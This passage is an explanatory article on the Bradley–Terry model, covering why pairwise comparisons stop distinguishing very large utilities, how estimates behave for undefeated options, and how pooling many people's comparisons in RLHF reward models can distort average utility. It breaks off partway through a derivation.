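# Effective Utility and Capping in Preference Learning: Why Pairwise Comparisons Stop Distinguishing Very Large Utilities

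## Utilities, pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference learning estimates how good people find various options from the judgments they make about them. These judgments are often pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. Researchers give each option a utility, a number for how good it is to one person, and use a statistical model to connect utilities with choices. The most common model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an option's chance of winning depends on how far its utility exceeds the other option's. Researchers have applied it to chess players, wines and universities, and AI developers use it to turn human judgments into a training signal for language models. A win probability cannot exceed one, so comparisons measure very large utilities poorly. Researchers disagree about how to handle this, and one proposal is to count utility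 only up to a cap.

### Comparing instead of scoring

If someone gives one film 80 points and another 60, the scores show which film they preferred and by how much. But scores are more informative than direct comparisons only if people score as accurately as they compare, and often they don't. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 workers in each. In one experiment, a random group of workers estimated what fraction of a box each circle filled, while the rest compared the circles directly. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive estimates was larger. These comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, against 6% for the direct comparisons, which also took workers about half as long.

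Direct comparison was faster than scoring in all seven experiments and had a lower error rate in six, though the difference was sometimes small. The error rates were 13% against 17% for guessing people's ages from photographs, and 40% against 42% for counting spelling mistakes. The seventh task, judging advertising taglines, has no correct answer, so the paper measured how often workers disagreed, and they disagreed slightly less when they gave scores.

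Scores are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 4 is another person's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The comparisons still gave higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. However, the comparisons produced a ranking in arbitrary units, so the researchers had to use ratings on which the experts agreed to place the paintings on the 1-to-5 scale.

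AI answers may have no natural scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two short AI-written poems about a goldfish and asks, "Which is better?" Most people could say which they prefer, but few could defend giving either poem a specific score, such as 7.4.

### The formula

Write u(x) for the utility of option x to one person. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that this person picks x over y is

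P(x beats y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The inverse temperature β, which some papers call the temperature, sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At β = 0, the person picks each option with probability 1/2, regardless of their utilities. As β grows, choices become less noisy, until the person almost always picks the option with higher utility.

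The quantity inside σ, β times the utility difference, is the scaled gap. It equals the log-odds that x wins, meaning the logarithm of the probability that x wins divided by the probability that it loses. Three values give a feel for it:

- At a scaled gap of 0 the options are equally good, and x wins with probability 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50.
- At 1, x wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73.
- At 2, x wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.135) = 0.88.

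Each extra unit of utility difference multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72. The probability of winning rises by 23 percentage points over the first unit and only 15 over the second, and the increases become very small at larger differences.

### What the choices leave open

Adding 100 to every utility leaves each difference u(x) − u(y) unchanged, so every win probability stays the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the utility scale. Someone choosing between two superb meals and someone choosing between two dreadful ones can leave identical records. Analysts set the zero by convention, and one common convention is to make the utilities sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

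Choices also don't determine the unit of utility. Suppose Ana's utilities for two holidays differ by 10 and her β is 0.1, while Ben's differ by 1 and his β is 1. Both have a scaled gap of 1, so both pick the better holiday 73% of the time. An observer of their choices cannot tell whether Ana cares ten times as much as Ben and chooses ten times as noisily, or is exactly like him. More data would not help, because the two descriptions give the same probability to every possible record. The formulas in Fang and colleagues' survey and in Lambert's book leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and measuring utility in units of log-odds. This is harmless for one person but matters when adding Ana's utility to Ben's.

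### Estimating utilities from choices

The standard way to estimate utilities is maximum likelihood: choose the utilities under which the recorded choices were most probable. If option w beat option l in a comparison, the model's probability for that result is σ(β(u(w) − u(l))). Taking logarithms and adding over all the comparisons gives the quantity to maximise,

L(u) = Σ log σ(β(u(w) − u(l))).

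With two options, the win rate alone determines the best-fitting scaled gap. If x beat y in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap is log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. With more options, the method also uses indirect evidence. If x leads y by a scaled gap of 1 and y leads z by 1, then x leads z by 2, because gaps add. The model therefore predicts an 88% win rate for x against z, even if nobody has ever compared them. At the best-fitting utilities, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

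If x has won every comparison it entered, raising u(x) always makes the observed choices more probable, so no finite estimate of u(x) exists. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite and unique estimates exist if and only if, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. When the condition fails, statisticians add a penalty for large utilities or a prior belief about which utilities are plausible. This gives the unbeaten option a finite utility, but its size depends on the penalty or prior as well as on the choices.

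### Where the logistic curve comes from

The formula may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple picture of how people choose. Each time a person considers an option, the impression it makes is its true utility plus some random noise. The person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. Writing ε for the noise, x beats y when

u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y), that is, when ε(y) − ε(x) < u(x) − u(y).

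The win probability is the chance that the difference between two random errors falls below the difference in utility, so the shape of the curve depends on the noise distribution. Normal, bell-shaped noise leads to the Thurstone model. Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right, leads to Bradley–Terry, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same spread follows a logistic curve. The spread of the noise is proportional to 1/β. Doubling both the utilities and the noise doesn't change which option makes the stronger impression, so β and the unit of utility can't be separated.

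Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain how each kind of noise could arise. An impression tends towards a normal distribution if it is the average of many small stimuli, and often towards a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them. They add that the two models usually fit real data about equally well, so the choice between them rarely matters in the range where both options win fairly often. Neither model accounts for carelessness. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is.

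The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the noise picture in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929 as a way of rating chess players (Hamilton and colleagues date the paper to 1928). It attracted little notice, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on the other options available. The Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related to it.

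### Training AI systems on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, brought the Bradley–Terry model into AI. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and trained the system to produce the behaviour people picked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the method to a general-purpose language model. The researchers first trained the model on example answers written by about 40 contractors, who then ranked between four and nine of its answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and used them to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a single score. They fitted it by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, with reward in place of utility, so the difference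 between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Unlike a table of chess ratings, the network can also score answers that nobody has compared. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, λ times a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from the starting model. They included the penalty because a reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point will produce answers that score well but are not good. Papers on RLHF often write β for λ or for 1/λ, which is unrelated to the β of the choice model.

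Lambert describes RLHF as one component of how developers now refine language models, alongside training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF remains the main tool where quality is a matter of preference. Its last step uses the size of the rewards, not just their ranking. If one answer's reward rises while the others stay the same, training shifts the language model further towards that answer, even if the ranking is unchanged. An error in the size of a reward can therefore change how the finished system behaves.

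### One person or many

So far, the utilities have belonged to one person, and the noise has been that person's inconsistency. But most collections of comparisons come from many people, who may want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the win probability of one answer over another as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the first. Standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices, so it treats disagreement as noise around a common opinion.

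With only one choice per person on a single pair, we can't tell whether people disagree because their choices are noisy or because their preferences differ. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they all had the same utilities and each independently picked the better answer with probability 0.84, two of them would agree 73% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. The rate would be the same if 84% of people always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other. Asking each person the same question several times would separate the cases, because people would sometimes change their answers only in the first.

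In a mixed population, the win probability of x over y is the average of the individual win probabilities. Even if every person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a single set of utilities generally cannot reproduce those averages for every pair. A fitted reward also need not equal the average utility, which is the mean of an option's utility over everyone in the population. Computing that mean requires a common unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities, which cannot be determined from their choices.

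Very large utilities are hard to distinguish even with a single person, a known β and as many comparisons as anyone could want. If an option that already wins almost every comparison becomes ten times better, it can gain only the few comparisons it used to lose. Its win rate barely changes, so it is hard to learn from comparisons how good the option is.

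## Why the win probability stops responding to very large utilities

Suppose a single judge makes every comparison, so that disagreement between people has no effect. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and we know β. Option A has a scaled utility (β times its utility) of 6, option B has 10, and every other option has 0. B's scaled utility is 4 higher than A's, enough for B to win 98% of direct comparisons between them. But against the options at 0, A wins 99.75% of its comparisons and B wins 99.995%, a difference of about one comparison in 400.

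### The chance of losing

An option with a scaled gap of d over its opponent loses with probability 1 − σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^d). When d is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the chance of losing is about e^(−d). This approximation is 14% too high at d = 2 and 0.25% too high at d = 6.

| Scaled gap d | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | e^(−d) | Comparisons per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
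| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0180 | 0.0183 | 56 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.00247 | 0.00248 | 404 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000335 | 0.000335 | 2,982 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 | 22,027 |

Raising the utility gap from 0 to 2 increases the chance of winning by 38 percentage points, but raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.03 points. This flattening is called saturation. The odds of winning keep growing, because every two-unit increase in the gap multiplies them by 7.4. Someone who knew the win probability p exactly could therefore calculate any gap, however large, as log(p/(1 − p)). But a finite number of comparisons gives only an estimate of p, and when p is close to one, a tiny error in p becomes a large error in the gap.

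Suppose the judge compares A with ordinary options 100 times and does the same for B. A wins all 100 with probability 0.78, and B wins all 100 with probability 0.995. About 78% of the time, both win every comparison, so their records are identical. Even after 1,000 comparisons, A has an 8% chance of a perfect record.

### The information in one comparison

The slope of the win probability measures how strongly it responds to the gap. Differentiating σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) gives

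σ′(d) = e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d))² = p(1 − p),

because 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is p and e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d)) is 1 − p. The slope is 0.25 when the options are equally good, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10.

The same quantity determines how precisely we can estimate the gap. If we estimate p by the share of wins in n comparisons, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). To turn an error in p into an error in d, we divide by the slope:

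standard error of d = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

Near p = 1, the share of wins is a less noisy estimate of p, but the slope shrinks faster than the noise does, so the estimate of the gap gets worse. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the precision, an amount called its Fisher information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that in units of utility instead of scaled utility, the information is β²p(1 − p), which can't exceed β²/4.

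Setting the standard error to 0.5 gives n = 4/(p(1 − p)), which is 16 comparisons for two equally good options, 38 at a gap of 2, about 600 at a gap of 5 and about 88,000 at a gap of 10. Measuring A against ordinary options takes about 1,600 comparisons, so measuring B takes 54 times as many.

Wins are nearly certain at any large gap, so only the rate of losses distinguishes a gap of 6 from a gap of 10. Here n is about four times the average number of comparisons per loss, so we expect about four losses. These must be losses that the model explains, not mistakes by the judge. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and four losses is close to the minimum for it to make sense. Even with 88,000 comparisons, B has a 2% chance of never losing.

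A standard error of 0.5 is stricter for B in relative terms, since it is 5% of a gap of 10 but 25% of a gap of 2. If we allow a 25% error for B as well, the formula gives only about 3,500 comparisons. But there is an 85% chance that B would win all of them, in which case the gap has no finite estimate.

Since only losses carry this information, a judge can be too reliable to help measure the size of the gap. For a fixed utility difference between two options, the information β²p(1 − p) rises with β, peaks when the scaled gap is about 2.4 and the better option wins 92% of the time, and then falls towards zero. A judge who never made a mistake would settle the order in a single comparison, but further comparisons would add nothing about the size of the gap.

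In an experiment close to this case, Fujii (2023, *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*) trained a neural network on pairs of images of handwritten digits, in which the higher digit always won. The network's average scores put the ten digits in the right order, from 0.06 for zero to 21.85 for nine. Neighbouring digits all differ by one, but the gaps between their average scores ranged from 1.3 (five and six) to 4.1 (eight and nine). With a faultless judge, the true gaps in log-odds would be infinite. Fujii attributes the finite scores to ambiguous handwriting, such as a seven that looks like a one. If so, the sizes of the gaps reflect how easily the network confused the images rather than how far apart the numbers are.

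The factor p(1 − p) also matters for the reward models that AI developers fit to comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an upper bound on the error in an estimated reward difference, with p(1 − p) in the denominator. The bound tends to zero as comparisons accumulate, so the method eventually finds the true differences, but the bound is very loose for lopsided pairs. The paper therefore recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

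### Why the order is easy to learn

If the judge compares A and B directly, B, the better option, wins 98.2% of the time. The majority of three comparisons is wrong about once in a thousand times.

Comparing two high-utility options with ordinary ones is a far less efficient way to tell them apart than comparing them with each other. For example, an observer might know that one option has a scaled utility of 6 and the other 10, but not which is which. The observer has the judge compare one of them with ordinary options 1,200 times, and concludes that its utility is 6 if it ever loses and 10 otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time. A single direct comparison between the two options is more accurate.

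A larger gap between two options' utilities makes it easier to learn which option is better but, beyond a certain point, harder to learn the size of the gap. Xing derives a minimum number of comparisons for deciding which option is better when we know the size of the gap but not its direction. For an error rate of at most 5%, the minimum is 325 comparisons at a scaled gap of 0.1, four at a scaled gap of 1 and one at a scaled gap of 4.

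### Saturation depends on the opponent

The win probability saturates when one option's scaled utility is far above its opponent's, even if both options are good or both are bad. A large utility is not hard to measure against a nearby one. If B has a scaled utility of 10 and its opponent has 9, B wins 73% of the time, and 20 comparisons are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5. The same is true of utilities of 1,010 and 1,009.

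*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) illustrates this with four players whose skills are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The top two never meet, so we can compare them only through their games against the other two. Both beat the weakest player essentially every time, so those games don't help us tell them apart. Enough games against the player at 199 do show who is better, because the best player wins 88% of them and the second-best wins 73%.

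If we know everyone else's skill, the Fisher information about one player is the sum of p(1 − p) over that player's games. Each term is at most e^(−|d|), so only opponents within a few units contribute much. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a model in which each game returns the difference in skill plus bell-shaped noise. In that model, a game against a distant opponent gives as much information as a game against a close one, so the loss of information comes from recording only who won.

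However, a close record isn't always informative. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the judge doesn't notice the difference, as when one of two fluent answers contains a subtle error. Xing represents poor attention as a small β for that pair. As β falls to zero, the choices approach a coin toss and the information, β²p(1 − p), also falls to zero, even though p(1 − p) approaches its maximum. A 50–50 record alone therefore can't show whether the utilities are close or far apart.

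### How the average win rate flattens

People often summarise an option by its average win rate over all its opponents. The middle column of the table shows this average when we replace the identical ordinary options with nine opponents that have scaled utilities of −4, −3 and so on up to 4. The last column shows the average after we add a tenth opponent with a scaled utility of 10.

| Scaled utility of the option | Average win rate against the nine | With a tenth opponent at 10 |
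|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.893 | 0.804 |
| 6 (A) | 0.978 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.909 |
| 10 (B) | 0.9996 | 0.950 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.988 |

Against the original nine opponents, the average rises quickly while the option is passing them. It gains 21 points between 0 and 2, and another 18 between 2 and 4. Above 4 the option has no opponents left to pass, so the curve flattens, gaining only 0.3 points between 8 and 10. Adding the strong opponent raises that last gain to 4 points, because an option at 8 usually loses to it and an option at 10 wins half the time. The difference between A and B grows from 2 points to almost 7.

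The strong opponent makes up only a tenth of the average here. With 1,000 opponents, it would make up a thousandth, and the curve would look flat again even if the judge had compared the strong opponent with A and B many times. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model avoids this dilution because it weights each comparison by how much information the comparison provides and combines chains of comparisons.

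*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes such chains as an electrical network. Each option is a junction, and each compared pair is a wire that conducts better the more often the pair is compared. The error in an estimated gap depends mainly on the resistance between the two options, plus a term for how well connected the whole network is. If we weight each comparison by p(1 − p), a lopsided pair conducts very poorly. Suppose the judge makes 10,000 comparisons of B with A and 10,000 of A with ordinary options. Together, these estimate B's lead over the ordinary options with a standard error of about 0.2. In 10,000 direct comparisons with ordinary options, B would lose 0.45 times on average, and most such sets of 10,000 would contain no loss.

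The route through A relies on gaps adding up exactly, so it works only if the logistic curve is accurate at both steps. It also requires an option like A. Han and colleagues assume in their main results that the range between the best and worst utility stays bounded as the number of options grows, which excludes a single option far above all the others. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses the Fisher information to account for both which items people compared and how widely the items differ in quality. One way to recover the missing information is to choose opponents so that the comparisons carry more Fisher information.

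### Options that never lose

Suppose B has 100 wins and no losses against ordinary options. The probability of that record is σ(d)^100, which is 0.16 at d = 4, 0.78 at d = 6 and 0.995 at d = 10. The probability keeps rising towards one as d grows, so no finite estimate of d fits best. But the curve is nearly flat beyond d = 8, so almost any large value fits about as well as infinity.

We can check Ford's 1957 condition for finite estimates by drawing an arrow from each winner to each option it has beaten. The condition holds if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly or through other options. It fails if an option is undefeated, because no arrow leads to that option. It also fails if A and B have each beaten the other but neither has lost to any of the other options, because no arrow leads from those options to A or B.

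Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what we can still conclude when the condition fails. If arrows lead from x to y and back, possibly through other options, the estimated chance that x beats y lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from x to y, the estimate is exactly 1. If they lead in neither direction, every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

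All of these cases can arise with A and B. Suppose the judge has compared each of them 100 times with ordinary options but never with each other, and each ordinary option has beaten every other, directly or through a chain of wins. About 78% of the time, neither A nor B has lost, and the estimated chance that B beats A is arbitrary. About 22% of the time, A has lost at least once and B hasn't. The estimated chance is then 1 and the estimated gap is infinite, because of a comparison that didn't involve B. If neither has lost to an ordinary option, but the judge has also compared A with B and each has won some of the time, the estimated gap between them is finite, near 4, while both remain infinitely far above everything else.

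Software can report a finite estimate for an undefeated option when the estimate should be infinite. The standard algorithm, which Zermelo published in 1929, improves its estimates in repeated steps and would need infinitely many to reach infinity, so the number it reports depends on when it stops. Butler and Whelan note that when such a procedure reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a faster method that divides a weighted count of an option's wins by a weighted count of its losses. For an undefeated option the second count is zero, so the method gives infinity in the first step.

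### What priors and penalties put in its place

Maximum likelihood is equivalent to starting with the belief that every utility, from minus infinity to plus infinity, is equally plausible. Newman points out that almost all of that range consists of enormous values. He suggests starting instead from the belief that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is the same as adding two fictitious comparisons with an average option to each option's record, one won and one lost. Every option then has at least one win and one loss, so finite estimates always exist.

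Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, lets the analyst choose how many fictitious wins and losses to add. If δ of each are added, an option that has won its only comparison has an estimated chance of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) of beating the same opponent again. The analyst can pick a reasonable value for this chance and solve for δ. The older Haldane-Anscombe correction adds a small constant to each count. Xing uses a constant of one half when analysing people's votes between language models.

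The choice of δ strongly affects the estimates for undefeated options. If we treat the ordinary options as a single opponent with utility zero, the estimated gap after n wins and no losses is log((n + δ)/δ).

| Fictitious wins and losses (δ of each) | Chance of winning again after one win | Estimated gap after 100 wins | Estimated gap after 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
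| 1/98 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

With 100 wins each, A and B receive the same estimate, which could be 4.6 or 9.2 depending on δ. Ten times as many wins would add about 2.3 to each estimate. So for an option that never loses, the estimate depends on δ and the number of comparisons, and only very indirectly on how good the option is.

Another common remedy is the ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood. Glickman shows that it behaves almost exactly like fictitious comparisons when utilities are near zero. It penalizes large utilities more heavily, because a squared penalty grows faster than the roughly linear one that fictitious comparisons produce. A ridge penalty matched to the first row of the table would give an estimated gap of 3.9 after 100 wins and 5.8 after 1,000.

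A ridge penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves that with such a prior there is always exactly one best estimate, and that winning more never lowers an option's score. It also proves that, for win-or-lose comparisons, no score can exceed twice the prior's variance times the number of opponents the option has faced, however good the judge thinks the option is.

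Analysts can choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Glickman did this with all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. Without a penalty, the estimates were already finite, and the gap between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Colorado Rockies was 1.37. With the fictitious-opponent penalty that predicted best, the gap shrank to 0.89, and the Brewers' predicted chance of beating the Rockies fell from 80% to 71%.

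Cross-validation works there because even the worst team often wins, so different penalties lead to noticeably different predictions. Win probabilities of 99.75% and 99.995% predict almost the same results, so a few hundred held-out comparisons would rarely show clearly which is more accurate. Glickman warns that very lopsided data may not contain enough information to choose a stable penalty.

### Order, size and relative size

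Saturation affects the order of the options least. We can't tell which of two strong options ranks higher when both have been compared only with weak ones, but a few direct comparisons between them restore the order.

The size of a gap is much harder to recover, because the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to e^d. Even with a precise estimate of the scaled gap, we need to know β to calculate the difference in utility.

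The ratio of two gaps does not have this problem for one judge with a constant β, since β cancels. We can know that B's lead over the ordinary options is five times C's without knowing the unit. But the ratio is wrong if saturation distorts one gap and not the other. Suppose option C has a scaled utility of 2 and wins 88 of its 100 comparisons with ordinary options, while B wins all 100. Adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss to each record gives estimates of 1.9 for C and 4.6 for B, so the estimated ratio is 2.4 when the true ratio is 5.

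This matters whenever someone weighs a large benefit against a small one. Suppose the judge wants to maximize expected utility and can either take C for certain or take a gamble that yields B if it succeeds and an ordinary option if it fails. The gamble is better whenever the chance of B exceeds 20%, but the estimates put that threshold at 42%. Although the estimates correctly rank B above C, a judge who relied on them would wrongly choose C whenever the chance of B was between 20% and 42%.

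## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled

Enough comparisons from a single judge with a known β will determine the size of any utility gap, though it may take millions. But when many people each answer only once, some facts about their average utility cannot be determined, no matter how many people answer.

Real data sets come close to one answer per person. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). A user's votes may also concern different tasks, and a person can want short answers for one task and long ones for another.

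### What one comparison per person reveals

One person's utilities for x and y differ by d = u(x) − u(y). As more people answer once each, x's win rate approaches the mean of σ(βd). But the sign of the mean of d determines which option has the higher average utility. Inverting σ recovers d for a single person, but it does not turn the mean of σ(βd) into the mean of d.

Suppose two towns are each choosing between a pool and a library. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has β = 10.

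| Town | Share of residents | Utility of pool | Utility of library | Chance of picking the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 99.995% |
| North | 2/3 | 0 | 0.11 | 25% |
| South | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| South | 2/3 | 0.11 | 0 | 75% |

The pool wins 50% of comparisons in both towns (exactly 50% if 0.11 is replaced with 0.10985). But in North the pool has an average utility of 0.33 and the library 0.07, while in South these averages are reversed. Asking every resident of a much larger town would not reveal this difference, because the comparisons would still split evenly in both cases.

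The option with lower average utility can even win most comparisons. If the library is worth 0.2 instead of 0.11 to two thirds of North's residents, it wins 59% of comparisons, although the pool's average utility is still 2.5 times the library's.

Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist for any curve that isn't a straight line. If people picked the pool with probability ½ + d/2, the pool's win rate would be ½ plus half the mean of d, so the town could work out the mean, which is what it needs to know. The logistic curve is nearly straight when βd is small, so mild preferences cause little trouble. The trouble comes from preferences strong enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

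### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost this way. They divide the average utility of the best option by the average utility of what a method chooses. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio in any population. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 5 means it may achieve only a fifth of that. They let the number of people grow without limit, so the ratio doesn't include errors from having too little data.

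In this framework, everyone is assumed to have the same β and utilities between 0 and 1. This makes β the scaled gap between the best and worst utilities anyone could have. If someone's favourite option has a scaled utility of 100 and their worst has 0, fitting them into the range from 0 to 1 requires β = 100. Very large utilities therefore appear as a large β.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to study elections, where voters rank candidates without random error. Losses can be much greater in that setting. Suppose half the voters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other half value b at 0.0001 and a at 0. The vote is a tie, although a has 10,000 times the average utility of b. Theorists usually exclude such cases by requiring, for example, that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even then, the distortion of any rule grows at least as fast as the square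 root of the number of options.

Noise reduces the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a moderate β, voters who prefer b by 0.0001 choose almost at random, so they can't cancel out an equal number of voters who care a great deal. The win rates therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel.

### A lower bound for every rule

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

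(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 10.00 |

For large β the bound is almost exactly β/2. It applies to any way of turning the comparisons into a choice, including random ones.

The proof constructs a population in which the comparisons contain no useful information. In this population, β = 10, and 4.76% of people assign a utility of 1 to option a and 0 to every other option. The remaining 95.24% assign 0 to a and 0.01 to every other option.

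When a randomly chosen person compares a with another option, a's supporters contribute 0.0476 × 0.99995 = 0.0476 to its chance of winning. Everyone else picks a with probability σ(−0.1) = 0.475, which contributes 0.9524 × 0.475 = 0.4524. The total is 0.5, so the comparison is even. Comparisons between two of the other options are also even, because nobody prefers one of them to another. Yet a's average utility is 0.0476, about 5 times that of every other option (0.9524 × 0.01 = 0.0095).

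Since every comparison is a fair coin toss, the records look the same whichever option is *a*. Under any rule, an option's chance of being selected therefore can't depend on which option is *a*. With *m* options, at least one has a chance of 1/*m* or less, and *a* could be that option. If *m* = 100, the selected option then has an expected average utility of at most 0.0099, and the ratio is 4.8. With two options, the same argument gives a ratio of 1.7, which is why the full bound needs many options.

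The factor of 5 comes from saturation. Someone who prefers an option by 0.01 picks it 52.5% of the time, which is 2.5 percentage points above half. Someone who prefers it by 1 picks it almost 100% of the time, which is almost 50 points above half. The second person gains 100 times as much utility but affects the win rate only 20 times as much. The same total utility therefore affects the win rates five times as much when many people each receive a little of it as when a few people each receive a lot.

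For any β, a tiny preference ε raises the win probability above ½ by about βε/4, because the slope of σ at zero is 1/4. A preference of 1 raises it by σ(β) − ½. Per unit of utility, the ratio of these effects is (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½), which simplifies to the bound above.

The Bradley–Terry model fits this population perfectly. It assigns every option the same utility and correctly predicts that, in every pair, each option is chosen half the time. An analyst who checked these predictions against new comparisons would find no errors, even though the model treats all the comparisons as coming from one indifferent person.

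Choosing the pairs carefully helps with a single judge but not here, because every pair is uninformative. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, confirm that the bound holds even if the method chooses each pair based on all earlier answers.

### How much the ratio depends on the assumptions

The ratio of 5 in this population corresponds to a difference in average utility of only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities reduces it from 5 to 1.07. Distortion is therefore only meaningful if zero has an independent meaning, such as the utility of an answer that is no use to anyone.

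The absolute loss can be larger in other populations. If the majority value the other options at 0.25 instead of 0.01, 45.9% of people must support option a for every comparison to remain even. Its average utility is then 0.459, against 0.135 for the others. The ratio falls to 3.4, but the difference, which doesn't depend on the choice of zero, rises to 0.32.

The average depends on the assumption that everyone has the same β, which puts their utilities in a common unit. The calculation then treats a utility of 1 for one of a's supporters as 100 times the benefit that someone else gets from a utility of 0.01. Choices alone can't establish this. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people would say that the population has no average utility to lose. Even those who accept them might deny that a is the best option if they count utility only up to a cap.

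### Two straight lines around the curve

The construction shows that a loss of this size can occur. To show how much average utility a win rate guarantees, Gölz and colleagues prove what they call a linearization lemma. It bounds the win probability above and below by expressions that are linear in the two utilities, so averaging the bounds gives expressions in the average utilities.

Brodkey and colleagues derive it from two lines. The tangent to the curve at d = 0 has slope β/4, and for positive d the curve lies below it. The chord joining the points at d = 0 and d = 1 has slope σ(β) − ½, and the curve lies above it between those points. At β = 10 the slopes are 2.5 and 0.5. For positive d, then,

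0.5d ≤ σ(10d) − ½ ≤ 2.5d.

For negative d the curve is the mirror image, so the two lines swap places. Combining the two cases, and using the fact that utilities are never negative, gives for each person

σ(10d) − ½ ≤ 2.5u(x) − 0.5u(y).

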